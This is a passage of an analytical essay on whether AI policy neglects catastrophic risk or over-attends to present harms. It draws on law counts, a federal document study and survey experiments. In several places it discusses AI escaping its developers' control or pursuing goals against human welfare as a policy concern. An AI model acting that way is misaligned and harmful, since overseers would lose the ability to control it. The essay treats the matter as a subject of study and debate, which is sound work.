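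Slow harms may also be the easiest to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this "trajectory neglect". A nuclear war or a pandemic is a vivid event, while a gradual change in how people think leaves nothing so definite to investigate. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic answer is acceptable, but after months of them the person may find it harder to consider any other view. The paper gives no evidence that this happens often. The neglected item in AI policy could be a long series of small ones, as with the treasurer's split bill.

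It is unclear how far this answers the charge that present harms are trivial. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But societies recovered from COVID-19, so it is better evidence that a crisis can reach everyone than that the damage would be permanent. Her scenario shows that a permanent collapse is conceivable, and she calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis further. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) treat inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy as extremely serious but doubt that they are existential.

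Anyone who makes this reply also accepts part of the triviality charge. If a present harm matters because it could lead to catastrophe, catastrophe is still the measure of importance. Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications, so a legislature that wanted to defend its agenda with her argument would first have to show which ones do.

The case is stronger where one remedy addresses both kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training text contained such material. Better filtering of that text could reduce both. They want AI safety to cover all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, with each project ranked by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank first, but they accept that it should get priority if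 it does. A supporter of the triviality charge could accept the same rule and expect work on catastrophe to rank first.

Other remedies conflict. A ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would also leave the market to a few companies, which would worsen Kolt's problem of one flaw spreading to many products. Open release spreads power more widely but could make a dangerous system impossible to recall. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central control over the most advanced systems with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage, much as financial regulators watch for a banking crisis. That might work, but governments would still have to decide whether to allow open release.

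### A reactor without a price

Nobody on Parkinson's committee disputed that the reactor would cost $10,000,000, though the members could not say whether it was worth that much. Any reader can compare that figure with $2,350 for the shed. Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed figure of this kind, which is the weakest point in the comparison with Parkinson.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Estimates of AI risk have a weaker basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe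 have no comparable record or model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Price thinks this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risk often have to act on rough and disputed judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that an uncertain risk is not zero, but the uncertainty makes bikeshedding much harder to prove. The minutes of a meeting would not show whether a legislator who spent an afternoon on deepfakes and ten minutes on extinction was avoiding a difficult subject, as Parkinson's members did, or had looked into it and concluded that the danger was remote.

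Brickworth's first doubt about the reactor was that its cost estimate was suspiciously round. Hinton's 10–20% estimate is also round, and someone should ask what it is based on. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the worst scenarios speculative, want governments to fund more research on AI risks, require developers of high-stakes systems to be more open, and protect whistleblowers.

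## Where attention goes, and whether one risk crowds out another

Parkinson invented the meeting he described, so he could say how long each debate lasted. Nobody seems to record how long debates about AI policy last, so people who study the subject count bills, laws and official documents by topic instead.

### What the counts show

MultiState, a company that tracks American state legislation, counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 new AI laws in 2025. According to its review, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, 67 of the laws (47%) restrict deepfakes. Two laws (1.4%), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal mainly with catastrophic risk. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, count 159 AI laws for the same year, which lowers the catastrophic-risk share to 1.3%.

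The pattern in 2026 looks similar. States had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen of them regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and Illinois added a law on catastrophic risk on 6 July. These two laws make up just under 2% of the new total of 110. The final share for 2026 will differ because California's legislature later passed another batch of bills. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) list employers, advertisers, healthcare providers and AI developers among those affected.

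These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. MultiState's tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts only bills that could affect private companies' AI. In *The State of State AI* (2025), it found 210 such bills that year, of which 20 passed. If both catastrophic-risk laws are among those 20, their share rises to 10%.

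*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by which of 24 AI risks they mention. The documents include laws, proposals, executive orders and agency guidance, and one document can mention many risks. A document gives a risk "good coverage" if it also sets out specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

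| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

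Two of the categories closest to catastrophic risk, dangerous capabilities and mass harm, come up more often than discrimination. (An appendix to the study seems to swap the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the counts are swapped too, weapons come up in 160 documents, which strengthens the point.) The triviality charge is better supported for loss of control, since AI that pursues its own goals comes up in about one document in eighteen. In Washington, then, the neglected serious risk would be loss of control in particular, since the possibility of people using AI to build weapons gets a fair amount of attention.

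Legislation against algorithmic discrimination has also fared poorly in the states, although critics of AI policy often cite discrimination as a small harm that gets too much attention. Legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against it in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues report that every one failed. In 2026 Colorado cut back the broad law it had passed two years earlier. Bills on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and chatbots, did well.

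### The laws that do address catastrophe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents to regulators. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is well below the mass death most people in this debate have in mind, but the law expressly covers models that escape their developers' control.

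Illinois took the same approach and added yearly independent audits. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

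Nearly all of this is what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. A company has to explain how it manages the danger, but the American laws leave it largely free to decide what to build.

### Why a law is not an hour of debate

Counting the decisions made at Parkinson's meeting would not have revealed a problem. The reactor and the shed would each have counted as one decision. The coffee took the longest but would have counted as none, because the committee postponed it.

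Counts of AI laws are also a poor measure of attention. A bill can take up months of argument and then fail, as SB 1047 did when California's governor vetoed it, while a bill nobody objects to can pass in minutes. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists frontier models among the subjects of bills under consideration in at least a dozen states, and most of that work will never appear in a count of laws. Brennen says frontier models have been at the forefront of state and federal policy debates for several years. If so, catastrophic risk takes up far more than 2% of the debate.

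A state that wants to punish people who make fake sexual images usually passes its own law, so deepfake laws multiply. Frontier laws need not, because only a few companies build frontier models, and a company that has written a safety framework for California has already done much of the work needed to comply in New York. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills of this kind, endorsed the Illinois one. According to Engine, OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the whole market. Three frontier laws could matter more than sixty deepfake laws, or less if the companies' frameworks turn out to be only paperwork.

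Some attention to AI risks does not lead to a law. The Trump administration has opposed state rules on frontier models but has also restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. Older laws may also cover an AI harm without mentioning AI. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks in the federal study, yet few of the documents mention finance. Hung and colleagues point out that the industry is heavily regulated and that their collection leaves out general laws.

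The counts give a minor document the same weight as a major executive order, and even a detailed measure may not work. According to MIT's *Risk Subdomain*, which describes the wider project, the language model that sorted the documents is also biased towards finding coverage of a risk wherever a document uses the language of governance. The counts can support a rough claim about which subjects lead to laws, but they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone thought about those subjects.

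### Is attention zero-sum?

Both charges usually assume that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other. Some people who worry about catastrophe answer the distraction charge with an analogy to policing. Nobody says that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, although newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. A scandal about incompetence may lead editors to run more stories about corruption, and these can replace stories about property prices or weight-loss drugs. By the same reasoning, worry about extinction could increase interest in other things that might go wrong with AI.

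A sceptic can reply that the analogy assumes both problems are real. Suppose the newspapers are full of stories about police officers possessed by demons, and an interviewer asks a police reformer about nothing else. The reformer will want to say that demons do not exist, that corruption does, and that talking about demons distracts from corruption. That is a reasonable complaint, at least about the interview. It also explains why people can agree that attention is limited and still disagree about whether a particular subject is a distraction.

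The mathematician Olle Häggström describes a more general version of the problem in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He treats work on existential risk and work on present harms as two parts of a larger field. If total attention to the field is fixed, one part can gain attention only if the other loses it. But attention to one part may increase interest in the whole field, and the other part may get some of the new attention. Suppose a newspaper runs ten AI stories a month, five on each kind of risk, and then adds three on existential risk. If it still runs only ten stories, the number on present harms drops from five to two. If reader interest grows enough that it runs sixteen, up to eight could be on present harms.

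Which of these happens is an empirical question. Häggström cites a December 2023 analysis by Grunewald, published after existential risk had suddenly become news that spring. Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of campaigners on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Campaigners on present harms gained followers faster during and after the spring than before, and large foundations kept funding their organisations.

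The search data were more mixed. Grunewald's statistical model linked a one standard deviation rise in searches about existential risk to a 0.3 fall in searches about copyright and a 0.3 rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most subjects, the effect was too small to tell from zero. The Bletchley Park summit was some evidence for crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk.

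This does not settle the question, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in every AI subject at the same time. Attention to present harms may have grown less in 2023 than it would have without the attention to existential risk. The analysis also provides little evidence on whether present harms crowded out existential risk. Searches about existential risk fell back after the spring while searches about several present harms kept rising, but this could have happened because present harms drew attention away or because existential risk was no longer news.

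In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström also cites, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with present harms. The largest test is a set of three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

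Compared with the control group, people who read the existential headlines gave these ratings:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (May) | +0.07, not significant |
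| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | −0.42, borderline (May) | +0.11, not significant |

The results marked "not significant" could easily be due to chance once the researchers correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. Only one result, the fall of 0.42, suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger experiment the next month did not replicate it. So the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about anything else.

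*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates its findings when it concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could give every risk the highest rating, whereas a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose. The experiments make it less likely that fear of extinction reduces the public's concern about present harms, but no participant had to divide up scarce time. The article also does not report whether reading only about immediate risks, as one group did, made people less worried about extinction.

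State legislation provides some evidence on whether either kind of risk crowds out the other. MultiState counted 99 state AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, so the number of laws is not fixed. California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, in the same year as a law on companion chatbots, and New York also passed laws of both kinds. In those two states, at least, a law on one kind of risk did not prevent a law on the other. It is much harder to know whether one delayed or weakened the other.

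### Is incomprehension the cause?

The federal documents don't fit well with the idea that policymakers neglect catastrophe because they don't understand it, as most of Parkinson's committee didn't understand the reactor. If that were the reason, difficult subjects would get little attention and easy ones a lot. Security flaws in AI systems are technical, yet they come up more often than any other risk. It's easy to understand that AI might make jobs worse, but only 36 documents mention inequality or worse jobs.

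Hung and colleagues think existing legal categories matter more. Officials already have laws and agencies for privacy and computer security, so they know what to write about AI in those areas. They write least where a harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* also finds that coverage follows what institutions can already do, although it gives alignment and control the highest average score of any category (1.04, against 0.30 for economic risks). Lack of understanding may still explain part of the pattern. Only nine federal documents mention the risks of many AI systems interacting, which is a new and very technical subject.

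Häggström instead attributes the quarrel between the two camps to a disagreement about whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström concedes that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if she is wrong, he considers efforts to silence the subject a serious mistake. He argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care.

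Häggström, whose sympathies are mainly with AI safety, adds that people who work on present harms often ask the other side to be quiet, but that he found few requests in the opposite direction. The story about demons suggests why. Someone who fears extinction can accept that biased hiring programs exist and still rank them lower, while someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy has no reason to spend any time on it.

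He is less convincing about why his opponents disagree. He says they rarely explain what is wrong with the argument for existential risk, so he looks for psychological causes, such as a habit of opening talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films. But people can understand an argument and still reject one of its steps, and Richards and colleagues did give reasons, as did Narayanan and Kapoor.

Lobbying is another possible cause. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had not acted because many of them are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But companies also lobby over present harms. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes their attempts to word chatbot safety rules to exempt some key products.

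Lobbying would therefore explain why expensive rules fail, whatever harm they address. That fits the record fairly well. The broad discrimination bills, which would have put duties on many businesses, failed. Only 28 of the 144 laws that MultiState counted put duties on private companies, and most of the 28 were narrow. A ban on making or sharing deepfakes falls largely on the people who misuse the technology, so companies have less reason to fight it. None of this shows that lobbying decided the outcome, and Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat from discrimination law partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes.

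Federal pressure may have pushed states more directly toward smaller subjects. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but exempted some areas, including child safety and data centres. States then passed many laws on both subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced them, though he says both would have attracted attention anyway. An earlier federal attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws seems to have had the opposite effect in New York, encouraging the state to pass the RAISE Act.

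Voters give legislators a further reason to prefer familiar harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones and expected both to matter about equally. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Brennen and colleagues expected the 2026 elections to encourage either easy legislative wins or bills written mainly for campaign speeches, especially on child safety. Such bills would let legislators show that they are contributing, much as the shed debate did for Parkinson's committee members.

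Voters' priorities are hard to separate completely from incomprehension. Among the obstacles Trippenbach and colleagues describe is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up. People who make this mistake about AI will think dangerous systems are further away than they are, and may vote accordingly. Better explanations could help with that, but would do much less to move a legislator who already understands the risk and expects that acting on it would bring a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or a lost election.
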